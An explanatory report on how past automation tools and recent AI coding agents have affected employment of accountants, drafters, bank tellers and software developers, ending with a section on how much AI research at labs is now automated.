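For accountants, the largest rival cause is economic growth. The Bloomberg figures imply that there were about 1.9 million accountants around 2019. Subtracting Planet Money's increase of 600,000 leaves at most about 1.3 million in 1980. Total employment grew by nearly half between 1980 and 2014. Growth at that rate from 1.3 million would have added about 600,000 accountants, which is the whole increase. If there were only 1 million accountants in 1980, the same rate would have added nearly 500,000, leaving a little over 100,000 attributable to spreadsheets, new laws and all other causes.

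The increase in accountants is roughly what one would expect if spreadsheets had made no net difference. They may still have cut the hours each set of accounts needed and raised demand for analysis by about as much.

Laws create accounting work directly. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American listed companies to assess their own financial controls. Companies had to buy this work whatever it cost, so cheap calculation did little to create the demand. It is unclear how many jobs the act created.

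Tax work is easier to measure because the Bureau counts jobs in tax preparation firms every month. In February, the busiest month, these firms employed 163,000 people in 2001, 238,000 in 2009 and 167,000 in 2019. Tax software was on sale throughout, so it cannot by itself explain both the rise and the fall. Changes in tax law, the recession and free online filing may all have contributed. The swing was about 75,000 seasonal jobs, which is small compared with the number of accountants.

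If offshoring had any effect on the number of accountants in the United States, it reduced it, so it cannot have caused the growth. It may have caused some of the recent fall.

### Drafters, factories and building sites

American manufacturing employed about 17 million people in 1996 and fewer than 13 million in 2025, a fall of about a quarter. The number of drafters fell by about two-fifths over the same period, from 310,000 to 180,200. About two-fifths of drafters now work on manufactured products, so half is a plausible share for 1996. If those drafters' jobs had fallen in step with manufacturing, about 40,000 would have disappeared, less than a third of the 130,000 drafting jobs lost.

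Construction explains even less of the long decline in drafting jobs. Building work collapsed after 2007, and many drafters must have lost their jobs in the slump, but the industry employed more people in 2025 than in 1996. The number of architects also grew by about 30 percent. If the number of drafters had grown at the same rate, there would now be about 400,000 of them.

That leaves perhaps 90,000 lost jobs to be explained by CAD, offshoring and everything else. The effect of offshoring is hard to estimate because employment statistics don't distinguish drawings made abroad from drawings made by engineers using CAD. CAD is still the most likely main cause, since it also explains why the number of engineers and architects, who ordered the drawings, grew while the number of drafters did not.

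### Occupations that used computers grew faster

Comparing many occupations makes it less likely that something peculiar to one of them, such as a building slump, will distort the result. Bessen followed 317 American occupations from 1980 to 2013. He measured automation by the share of workers in each occupation who said in government surveys between 1984 and 2003 that they used a computer at work. He reasoned that someone has to use a computer to start and control an automated task.

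On average, 42 percent of workers used computers. Employment in an occupation at that level grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than in one with no computers. When Bessen allowed for how easily each occupation's work could move abroad, the difference rose to 1.7 points, because jobs that use computers are often ones that firms can send overseas. Over 33 years, a difference of 1.7 points a year compounds to 74 percent more employment.

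Bessen compared successive decades to check whether employment growth in an occupation led to more computer use, rather than the reverse. Computer use in one decade predicted employment growth in the next, but employment growth did not predict later computer use.

These estimates leave out what happens to other workers, so Bessen also measured average computer use across each occupation's whole industry. Occupations grew more slowly when others in their industry used computers, as might happen to typists whose managers get word processors. His preferred estimate implies that an occupation without computers, in an industry where average use is 60 percent, would grow about 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly and end up 17 percent smaller after 33 years.

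Subtracting the jobs lost to computer use in other occupations from the jobs gained through an occupation's own computer use leaves a net employment gain of 0.45 percent a year, or about 16 percent over the period. Two other versions of the calculation gave net gains of only 0.11 and 0.13 percent a year, too small to distinguish from zero. The gains went mostly to better-paid workers. About 17 percent of workers in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations used computers, compared with 70 percent in the highest-paid quarter, and the lowest-paid quarter had a net loss of 0.43 percent a year.

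Bessen says that his analysis is not strictly causal. Computer use is highest in well-paid jobs that require a degree, and demand for graduates may have been growing for other reasons. Employment grew faster in occupations that already used computers more, but this association disappeared when he replaced the level of computer use with its rate of growth.

Bessen's measure, computer use, is also only loosely related to automation. Its correlation with experts' ratings of how automated each occupation is was 0.45, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in those ratings. It can miss complete automation, because operators replaced by an automatic telephone exchange never use a computer. Bessen also had to drop 24 occupations that did not appear in the data every year. They employed less than 3 percent of workers, but occupations that are dying out are especially likely to be missing.

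### Occupations that machines could do shrank

*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) estimates an occupation's exposure to automation as the share of its tasks that robots, machines or computers without AI could do with no human involved. Fan used the language model GPT-4o to classify 19,200 tasks in 862 occupations from their descriptions. The estimated exposure is 3 percent for chief executives, 19 percent for electrical engineers and 51 percent for sewing machine operators.

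Between 1980 and the 2010s, the most exposed occupations lost 1.2 log points of employment share relative to the least exposed. If one of the most exposed occupations and one of the least exposed had started with equal numbers of workers, the first would have ended with about 30 workers for every 100 in the second. Using a survey that follows the same people over time, Fan also found that hourly pay in the most exposed occupations fell by 40 percent relative to the least exposed.

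In Fan's model, workers recovered only about a fifth of their lost wages by changing occupations, because automation affects similar jobs at the same time. For example, a machine operator's skills are most useful in other factory jobs, which were also losing workers.

Some of Fan's exposure scores look doubtful. Licensed practical nurses score 47 percent, almost as high as sewing machine operators, although machines have hardly begun to replace nurses. The model also made its judgements in hindsight, and may have learned from its training text which occupations had declined. The employment comparison cannot separate automation from imports, which hit many of the same factory jobs. However, the economist Michael Webb, who compared the wording of patents with job descriptions, also found large falls in employment and pay where exposure to earlier automation was high. Marlar describes Webb's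 work in *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market*, a review that the Bureau commissioned, but concludes that researchers lack the data to understand fully how new technologies affect jobs.

Bessen and Fan reach opposite results mainly because they rank occupations differently. Bessen measures how much workers use computers, while Fan measures how much of their work machines could do without them. Computer use rises with pay, but exposure to automation is concentrated in manual jobs that need less reasoning. Bessen would therefore classify many of Fan's most exposed occupations as light computer users, and he also finds that low-paid occupations lost out.

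Drafters would probably rank high on both measures, because they worked at computers all day and the computers took over much of their drawing. Going by Bessen's average, we would have expected drafting jobs to grow, so heavy use of a tool doesn't reliably show that it will add jobs.

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, measured labour-saving and labour-augmenting technology separately. They had a language model sort each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine, then searched for important patents whose text resembled those tasks. They treated patents resembling routine tasks as labour-saving and those resembling non-routine tasks as labour-augmenting. Employment in the affected jobs fell when labour-saving technology advanced and rose when labour-augmenting technology advanced.

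That supports the explanation that Bessen and Fan were looking at different kinds of change. Kogan and colleagues also used tax records to follow individual earnings from 1978 to 2016. They found that, even as jobs increased, labour-augmenting technology raised the earnings of newcomers but slightly reduced those of established workers, especially those who were older or better paid. FORTRAN might have had a similar effect on experienced assembly-language programmers in 1957, since it made some of their skills less valuable even as the occupation grew.

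*Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (Dillender and Forsythe, 2019) is the study closest to the spreadsheet case. It analysed more than eight million job advertisements for office and administrative support staff, posted in 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. Employers most often asked for software like Word and Excel. Where employers asked for one standard deviation more software, office support employment fell by about 1 percentage point, yet total employment as a share of the population rose by about the same amount. College graduates in office jobs earned over 3 percent more.

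Local employers might adopt software because their labour market is changing, so Dillender and Forsythe predicted each area's adoption from national trends and the area's earlier mix of jobs. This makes it more credible that the software caused the changes, although a job advertisement that mentions Excel shows only that the employer wanted someone who knew it. The pattern agrees with the longer record for bookkeeping clerks, whose numbers fell and whose pay rose.

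### What forecasters missed

Actual employment can also be compared with what informed people expected. In his 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel took 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples and compared the Bureau's forecasts for 2008 to 2018 with what happened. The Bureau forecast employment in the whole group very accurately, expecting growth of 7.8 percent when the actual figure was 7.5 percent, but its forecasts for single occupations were often badly wrong.

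| Occupation | Forecast change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Loan officers | +10.1% | −3.5% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |

A gap between forecast and outcome does not measure a tool's effect. The Bureau's researchers attribute most of the fall in telemarketing to caller ID and do-not-call registers. Translation software improved greatly, but the number of translators still grew by half because business was becoming more international.

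Handel also found that steep decline is rare. From 1999 to 2018, 15 percent of occupations, with 9 percent of the jobs, shrank by a quarter or more per decade. The losses also came late. Among his 27 examples, the occupations that earlier computing had already affected grew by 2.7 percent between 2008 and 2018, while total employment grew by 6.6 percent. The number of data entry keyers fell by two-thirds between 1999 and 2018, and the number of typists by four-fifths, although word processors had been common in offices since the 1980s. A study that ended ten years after a tool arrived would have missed much of its effect.

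### Telephone operators and typesetters

People remember compilers, spreadsheets and CAD partly because programmers, accountants and engineers are still here to use them. Choosing cases in this way makes automation look kinder than it was. Handel's counts include several occupations that fared much worse:

| Occupation | 1999 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | 50,820 | 5,160 | −90% |
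| Switchboard operators | 248,570 | 71,600 | −71% |
| Prepress workers, the nearest category to typesetters | 109,350 | 29,990 | −73% |
| Word processors and typists | 271,310 | 53,130 | −80% |
| Computer programmers | 528,600 | 230,470 | −56% |
| All occupations | 114.7 million | 134.2 million | +17% |

For telephone operators, the hours of work needed per call fell almost to zero. Americans made far more calls than they had in the days of manual switchboards, but callers dialled for themselves and exchanges made the connection, so the extra calls created hardly any work for operators.

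The decline probably went further than the table suggests. The Bureau counted 299,000 telephone operators in 1980. If that figure covered only telephone company employees, 98 percent of the jobs were gone by 2018. If it included switchboard operators in offices and hotels, which seems more likely, the total was about the same in 1999 and then fell by three-quarters.

Typesetters had already lost much of their work to designers when the Bureau's series began in 1999, so the 73 percent fall is only the later part of the decline. Desktop publishing caused only part of that fall, because newspapers and magazines were also losing readers and advertisers to the internet, which left fewer pages to prepare.

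Programmers appear in the table because they had the third-largest loss of jobs among the occupations Handel tracked. He left out occupations whose decline he believed was caused by changes in official coding, so the number of jobs that employers still called programming probably did fall. But some programmers probably continued their work under the title of developer, whereas telephone operators had no closely related occupation that was growing.

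### Bank tellers

The bank teller is the standard example of a job that survived automation. Cash machines do what used to be a teller's main task, yet the number of American tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. The technology trade association CCIA reports a smaller rise, from about 500,000 in the 1980s to nearly 600,000, while banks installed some 400,000 machines.

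The usual explanation is a scale effect. Cash machines let a bank run a branch with fewer tellers, so it could afford to open more branches. The blog post *ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* reports that between 1988 and 2004, tellers per branch fell by more than a third while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. The two changes nearly cancelled out, since two-thirds of the tellers in 1.4 times as many branches is about 93 percent of the original number.

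But deregulation also allowed banks to open more branches. If deregulation accounts for all the new branches, cash machines eliminated about a third of the teller jobs that would otherwise have existed, and the total held up only because the law happened to change around the same time. If banks opened the new branches because cash machines made them cheaper to run, the machines eliminated few teller jobs overall. The actual effect is probably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the total number of tellers.

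In 2016 Bessen calculated that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers had grown by 2 percent a year since 2000, and he suggested that the cash machine might be a representative case of automation. But the growth was already ending. Fortune (2026) dates the real disruption from about 2010, when mobile banking spread. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run. Phones let customers do the work themselves, such as paying in a cheque by photographing it, so many branches became unnecessary and banks began to close them.

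According to Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2010 and advertised vacancies by almost two-thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers in 2025. That is 43 percent below the 600,000 usually quoted for 2010, so the two sources must have counted tellers differently in 2010.

Fortune notes that the expansion of branches also created jobs for loan officers, credit analysts and fraud specialists, but the Burning Glass Institute found that only 4 percent of tellers move into higher-paying roles such as loan officer. The Bureau expects another 13 percent of teller jobs to disappear by 2035, which would leave 294,500, about as many as in 1970, when cash machines were new.

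## What has happened to software developers since AI began writing code?

AI systems now write much of the code that software developers used to type, automating part of their work as compilers did in the 1950s. In early 2026 the United States had more software developers than in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and software output had grown too. But since ChatGPT's release, jobs that involve a lot of programming have grown much more slowly, and employers have hired fewer beginners. Economists disagree about how much of the slowdown was caused by AI, because interest rates rose, tax rules changed and a pandemic hiring boom ended at about the same time.

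### From request to finished change

A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to read and edit files and run programs. Suppose an online shop's discount codes expire at midnight in New York, and the owner wants them to expire at midnight in each customer's time zone. A developer describes the change in plain English. The agent searches the shop's code for every place that checks the expiry date, edits each one, writes tests for customers in several time zones and runs them. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again. When all the tests pass, it submits the change with a short description, and a developer accepts or rejects it.

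A compiler needs a complete and exact program, while an agent fills the gaps in a vague request by guessing. The shop may not know where every customer is, so the agent has to pick a rule, such as using the delivery address. The agent's tests check that the code follows this rule, so they will pass even if the owner wanted a different one. The developer still has to decide what the software should do, notice the agent's guesses and take responsibility for the result. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) also expects that people will have to design new products and verify the software, at least in the near future.

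Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) looked at software in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* because AI is further along there than in any other profession. The employment figures so far give more support to their claim that AI hasn't replaced software engineers than to their prediction that it won't.

### More software

Bessen cites case studies in which AI raised each developer's software output by 30 percent, 50 percent or more. In the employment formula, that makes *k*, the fraction of the old hours still needed, about three-quarters or two-thirds. These studies date from before the spring of 2026, and agents have improved since.

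Bessen also estimates that the country's software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output has grown faster, by about 9.3 percent a year, so employers have needed about 3 percent more developers each year. Bessen calls the recent figures only suggestive because they cover three years. They also depend on estimates of how much software prices have fallen, which are difficult to make for products that keep changing.

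Between 2003 and 2025, output per developer rose by 150 percent and the number of developers still grew, so Bessen doubts that another 50 percent rise would reduce employment. The effect on jobs would depend on how fast the rise came. At 9.3 percent a year, software output takes about four and a half years to grow by half. If agents raised each developer's output by half in two years, buyers would have to take 22 percent more software each year to keep all developers employed. Bessen accepts that the pattern could reverse if customers ran out of uses for new software, as they did for cloth, or if software no longer needed any human labour.

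### More developers, but slower growth

Bessen counts a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) finds that developers were also a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021.

Employers report fewer developers than households do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives 1,687,890 software developers in May 2025, plus 92,230 people in the narrower occupation of computer programmer. There were 109,870 programmers a year earlier, according to *Computer Programmers salary*, a website that reproduces the Bureau's data, so their number fell 16 percent in a year. The Bureau bases its May 2025 estimates on surveys from November 2022 to May 2025, so a sudden change in 2025 would barely affect them.

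ADP Research, part of a large payroll company, found that the country employed fewer developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, which conflicts with the other counts. ADP's data cover only its own clients. Bessen's figure is for 2026, but the two-year difference alone can't explain so large a conflict.

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, avoid some of the trouble with job titles. They group all occupations in which programming is an important skill, including developers, programmers, web developers and database administrators. These "coders" held about 5.8 million jobs in late 2022. Their number grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT's release and has grown by only about 1 percent a year since.

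The two sets of figures are consistent if people have been moving between job titles. Growth of 1 percent a year would have added about 190,000 coders by February 2026. If developers gained 400,000 jobs over the same period, the other coding occupations must have lost about 200,000. Some of those workers probably became developers and kept doing similar work, as programmers did in earlier decades.

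To check whether growth in coder employment slowed only because growth slowed in the industries that employ coders, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if their share of each industry's jobs had stayed the same. Coder employment was already falling behind this benchmark by about 1 percent a year before ChatGPT, and afterwards it fell behind by about 3 percentage points a year more. Over three years, the extra shortfall comes to roughly 500,000 jobs.

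Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, since many people who would have become coders found other work, some of which may now involve programming. The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When they made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the results still pointed to a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant. Employers may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to save labour later, which would reduce employment before the tools replaced any work.

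AI companies have not created enough jobs to offset this. Crane and Soto estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employ fewer than 15,000 people. Even six times that number would equal less than 2 percent of the number of American coders.

### Vacancies and pay

Developer job listings on Indeed fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023, according to Crane and Soto, then stayed roughly flat before edging up. Pallás (2026), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, points out that listings peaked before ChatGPT existed. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that American software listings had risen by 15 percent, mostly for senior and AI-related jobs. If listings rose 15 percent from less than half their peak, they would still be more than 40 percent below it.

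The recovery may already be fading in the technology industry. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, concluded in November that demand for engineers had stalled. British employers sound more optimistic, with 48 percent planning to employ more software staff, according to The Global Recruiter's *Tech "Job-pocalypse" Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture* (2026). That figure comes from a charity that trains people for technology jobs, and hiring plans often change.

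Over the three years in the table, developers' pay has roughly kept up with prices, which rose by about 10 percent, but has risen slightly less than other workers' pay. The 2022 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023).

| Average annual pay | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | $132,930 | $148,100 | +11% |
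| All occupations | $61,900 | $69,770 | +13% |

If beginners now make up a smaller share of developers, that alone should have raised average pay, so developers with the same experience may have had no real increase. *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a jump in pay for senior developers, but the official averages to May 2025 show little sign of it.

### Fewer beginners

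Total employment is a poor guide to how beginners are doing, because people aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the workforce. The best-known evidence about them is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses ADP's payroll records to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how easily a language model could do their tasks, as rated by GPT-4. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants and customer service staff.

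Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. Older workers had no comparable gap.

Earlier versions of the study gave 13 percent and then 16 percent, after adjusting for changes at each firm. The simpler measure behind the 19 percent would have given 15 percent in July 2025, so the gap has widened by less than the headline figures suggest.

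The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers left their jobs at a lower rate than before in both exposed and unexposed occupations. This resembles what happened to keypunch operators, whose employers could cut jobs without dismissing many people.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues work, publishes monthly updates for individual occupations. Its October 2026 update shows far fewer developers aged 22 to 25 than in 2022, modestly fewer in the next-youngest groups, and more in the older groups. Lichtenberg reports research by the Burning Glass Institute and the charity Girls Who Code showing that advertised developer jobs for beginners also fell, by 27 percent in four years.

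The effect of AI on employment seems to depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations using data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where users tended to hand whole tasks to the model, but showed no such pattern where users tended to work through tasks with its help. If handing over whole tasks causes the losses, coding agents are bad for beginners' job prospects, because they let a developer hand over an entire code change.

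National surveys show a much smaller gap overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll data with the Census Bureau's annual household survey for 2022 to 2024. The table shows the difference in the youngest workers' employment growth between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed.

| Sector | Payroll data | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 points | −2 points |
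| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The payroll data therefore probably overstate the problem for young Americans in general. But the two sources agree closely for the sectors that include most software companies, so their disagreement elsewhere does little to weaken the evidence about developers.

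### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and taxes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates hurt companies that borrow to pay developers now for products they will sell later. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the rate rises but before ChatGPT.

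Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. After adjusting for this sensitivity, they estimated a gap of 18 points between the most and least exposed occupations. Their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on software. A better argument is that rates later stabilised and fell while the gap for young workers kept widening.

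But they agree that AI does not explain the early part of the decline. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) compared occupations within the same firms and found a significant fall in young workers' employment only from 2024. The coders in Crane and Soto's study also fell clearly behind their benchmark only in the middle of 2024. One would expect AI to start having an effect around then, because the best models' score on one set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. Something else must therefore have caused most of the collapse in vacancies in 2022 and 2023.

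Part of the decline was the end of a hiring boom. Employment at software publishers grew by more than 10 percent a year between February 2020 and October 2022 and then stopped growing. Crane and Soto find that employment in the industries with the most coders is now close to its pre-pandemic trend. Among young workers, employment in occupations exposed to AI gained about 13 points on employment in unexposed ones by mid-2020 and had lost all of that by late 2022. If this were only a return to normal, the decline should have stopped there, but exposed occupations lost another 17 points.

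A change in tax law made developers more expensive in the same year. Until 2022, an American company could immediately deduct the full cost of developing software from its taxable income. From 2022, it had to spread the deduction over five years, with a tenth in the first. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers made no profit, but it now owed tax on $900,000, or $189,000 at the 21 percent rate. Crane and Soto cite one study that found the change reduced research spending and another that found no reduction in firms' own research.

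Brynjolfsson and colleagues find nearly the same gap for young workers when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations. The tax change therefore cannot explain the wider pattern, but this test does not measure how much the change hurt young developers. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States, and the number of young developers had not recovered by October 2026. This weakens the tax explanation but does not rule it out, because employers may need longer to change their hiring.

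Education could also be part of the explanation. Allowing for the proportion of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap for young workers, from 18 to 9 points. Students whose education suffered in the pandemic may have been less attractive to employers, regardless of AI. But AI is also best at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

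Research on other countries has not settled the matter. A 2025 study of Danish workers by Humlum and Vestergaard, cited by Crane and Soto, found that generative AI had little effect on pay or employment. The study appeared before most of the recent improvement in coding agents, and Danish employers may respond differently from American ones.

There is good evidence that Americans are producing more software, and fairly good evidence that more people work as developers. The evidence does not show that more beginners are finding work. AI has probably contributed to the shortage of beginners' jobs since 2024, but nobody has convincingly measured how much.

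### Where senior developers come from

New developers traditionally start with small fixes, tests and minor features. AI agents can now do much of this work. These tasks also gave employers some useful code in return for the time senior staff spent training beginners.

Beginners learn things that no textbook contains this way, such as which parts of a system break when someone changes them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this tacit knowledge and find that experienced workers' employment has grown faster in occupations that depend on it. Developers need the same knowledge to review an agent's work. For example, the discount-code change looks correct to anyone who doesn't know that the shop has no reliable address for some customers.

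The decline of the programmer title may have removed another route into the profession, since some programmers become software developers with experience, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) describes new graduates responding to a difficult job market by learning to work with AI. These skills may help individual applicants, but they do not replace years of experience on real systems.

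A drop in the number of beginners takes years to reduce the number of senior developers. If 1.69 million developers each work for 30 years and spend the first five as juniors, about 56,000 people have to enter each year to keep the total steady. If the number entering falls by a fifth, or about 11,000 a year, the number of seniors does not change for five years. After 15 years, there are about 110,000 fewer seniors, a drop of 8 percent.

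No single employer has much reason to train beginners, because a competitor can hire them as soon as they are trained. Every company would benefit from having more experienced developers in ten years, but each can save money by leaving the training to others. AI may also learn to do senior developers' work, in which case employers will need fewer of them. Companies that have stopped hiring beginners are in effect relying on this, whether or not they intend to.

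Under Autor and Thompson's model of expertise, the fall in beginners' jobs suggests that AI is doing the easy parts of programming and making the job harder to enter, as accounting software did for clerks. The Burning Glass researcher quoted by Lichtenberg says "the bar is going up". The model also predicts higher pay for those who still qualify, but the pay data are less clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, but the difference later shrank. Part of the difference may exist only because companies stopped hiring the beginners they would have paid least.

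## How much of AI research is now automated?

By late 2026, coding agents at AI companies did most of the work of writing the code for experiments, running it and tabulating the results. People still made most of the decisions about which experiments to run and what the results meant.

According to Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so research grew far less than code output.

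### One experiment from start to finish

Language models learn by predicting huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where the same page may appear hundreds of times. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would write better programs if it were trained on fewer duplicates. To test this, the researcher trains two small models on equal amounts of text, one with the duplicates and one without, and gives both the same 5,000 programming problems.

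People still mainly choose the research questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's research up to August, says that people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI also sorted the text from its researchers' coding agents by type of work, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. Measuring by amount of text understates planning, because a decision that shapes weeks of work may take one sentence.

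The researcher then designs the test, deciding how large the models should be, how much text they should read and what counts as a duplicate. Agents often settle the details. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from users in many occupations. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The details can matter a lot. An agent that treats two pages as duplicates when half their sentences match will remove far more text than one that looks for exact copies.

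Agents have taken over writing code more completely than any other step of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test, given to each new model, in which Claude must speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But agents are still unreliable on some kinds of code. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the process of running a trained model to get answers.

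The next step is to obtain compute, the processing power for training and testing the models. Two small models need little of it, but a large training run can cost millions of dollars. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds that people still make such expensive decisions. Agents can do little to ease this step, because writing code faster does not create more chips. Compute is also so scarce that researchers quickly use whatever becomes free. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026 for security reasons, experiments on other models took up about 85 percent of the capacity this freed.

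Agents also monitor running experiments. According to Udinmwen, they succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs. When something breaks, they can often find the fault. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken an engineer two or three days. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

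Agents do well at analysing the duplicates experiment, which means counting the problems each model solved and comparing the scores by type of problem. On CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, the success rate rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to nearly 100 percent fifteen months later.

Agents help researchers decide what the results show and what to do next, but people usually make the decision. OpenAI found that over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. According to Udinmwen, agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own by November.

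### How Anthropic arrived at 26 percent

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate uses a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

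The two levels below full autonomy account for most of the work. AI "collaborates" when it does large pieces under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. In the duplicates experiment, the researcher would ask for a program that removes duplicates, look at it, then ask for a program that trains the models. AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve its work. The researcher would ask whether duplicates make the model worse at programming, and the agent would return results.

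Over 90 percent of Anthropic's work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none of the kinds of work it measured was fully autonomous. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

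Claude rated its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness, although the definitions leave less room for inflated ratings than a general question about usefulness would. The sample also depends on written records, which probably miss some of the thinking and conversation in which researchers decide what to do. The rise from under 1 to 26 percent may look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just below the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement in the model would have moved them all up to it within a few months.

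OpenAI's main measure is how long its agents work. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, and Pistillo and colleagues report that the figure reached 5.7 by November. Ten agents that each spend an hour on the same problem count as ten hours even if the researcher keeps only one answer, so a day of agent time is not equivalent to a day of human work. The median OpenAI researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day in August, at the prices customers pay. Over 250 working days that comes to $150,000, about the average annual pay of an American software developer.

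### Faster code and faster progress

The figures for Anthropic show how much the answer depends on what one measures.

| What increased | Compared with | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day, April–June 2026 | 2024 | 8 times |
| Code per engineer per day, July–September 2026 | 2024 | over 45 times |
| Researchers' own estimate of their output, March 2026 | working without AI | about 4 times |
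| Speed at which models improved, since October 2025 | March 2024 to October 2025 | about 1.9 times |

The first two rows may define the measure slightly differently, since one is for the typical engineer. Even so, research can hardly have sped up more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

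The last row comes from METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They used an index that combines Anthropic's models' scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, and compared how fast it rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the later speed as 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval).

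The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The benchmarks also mostly contain tasks with clear answers. However, the index includes models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that these models rule out a single jump followed by progress at the old speed, which the public models alone could not.

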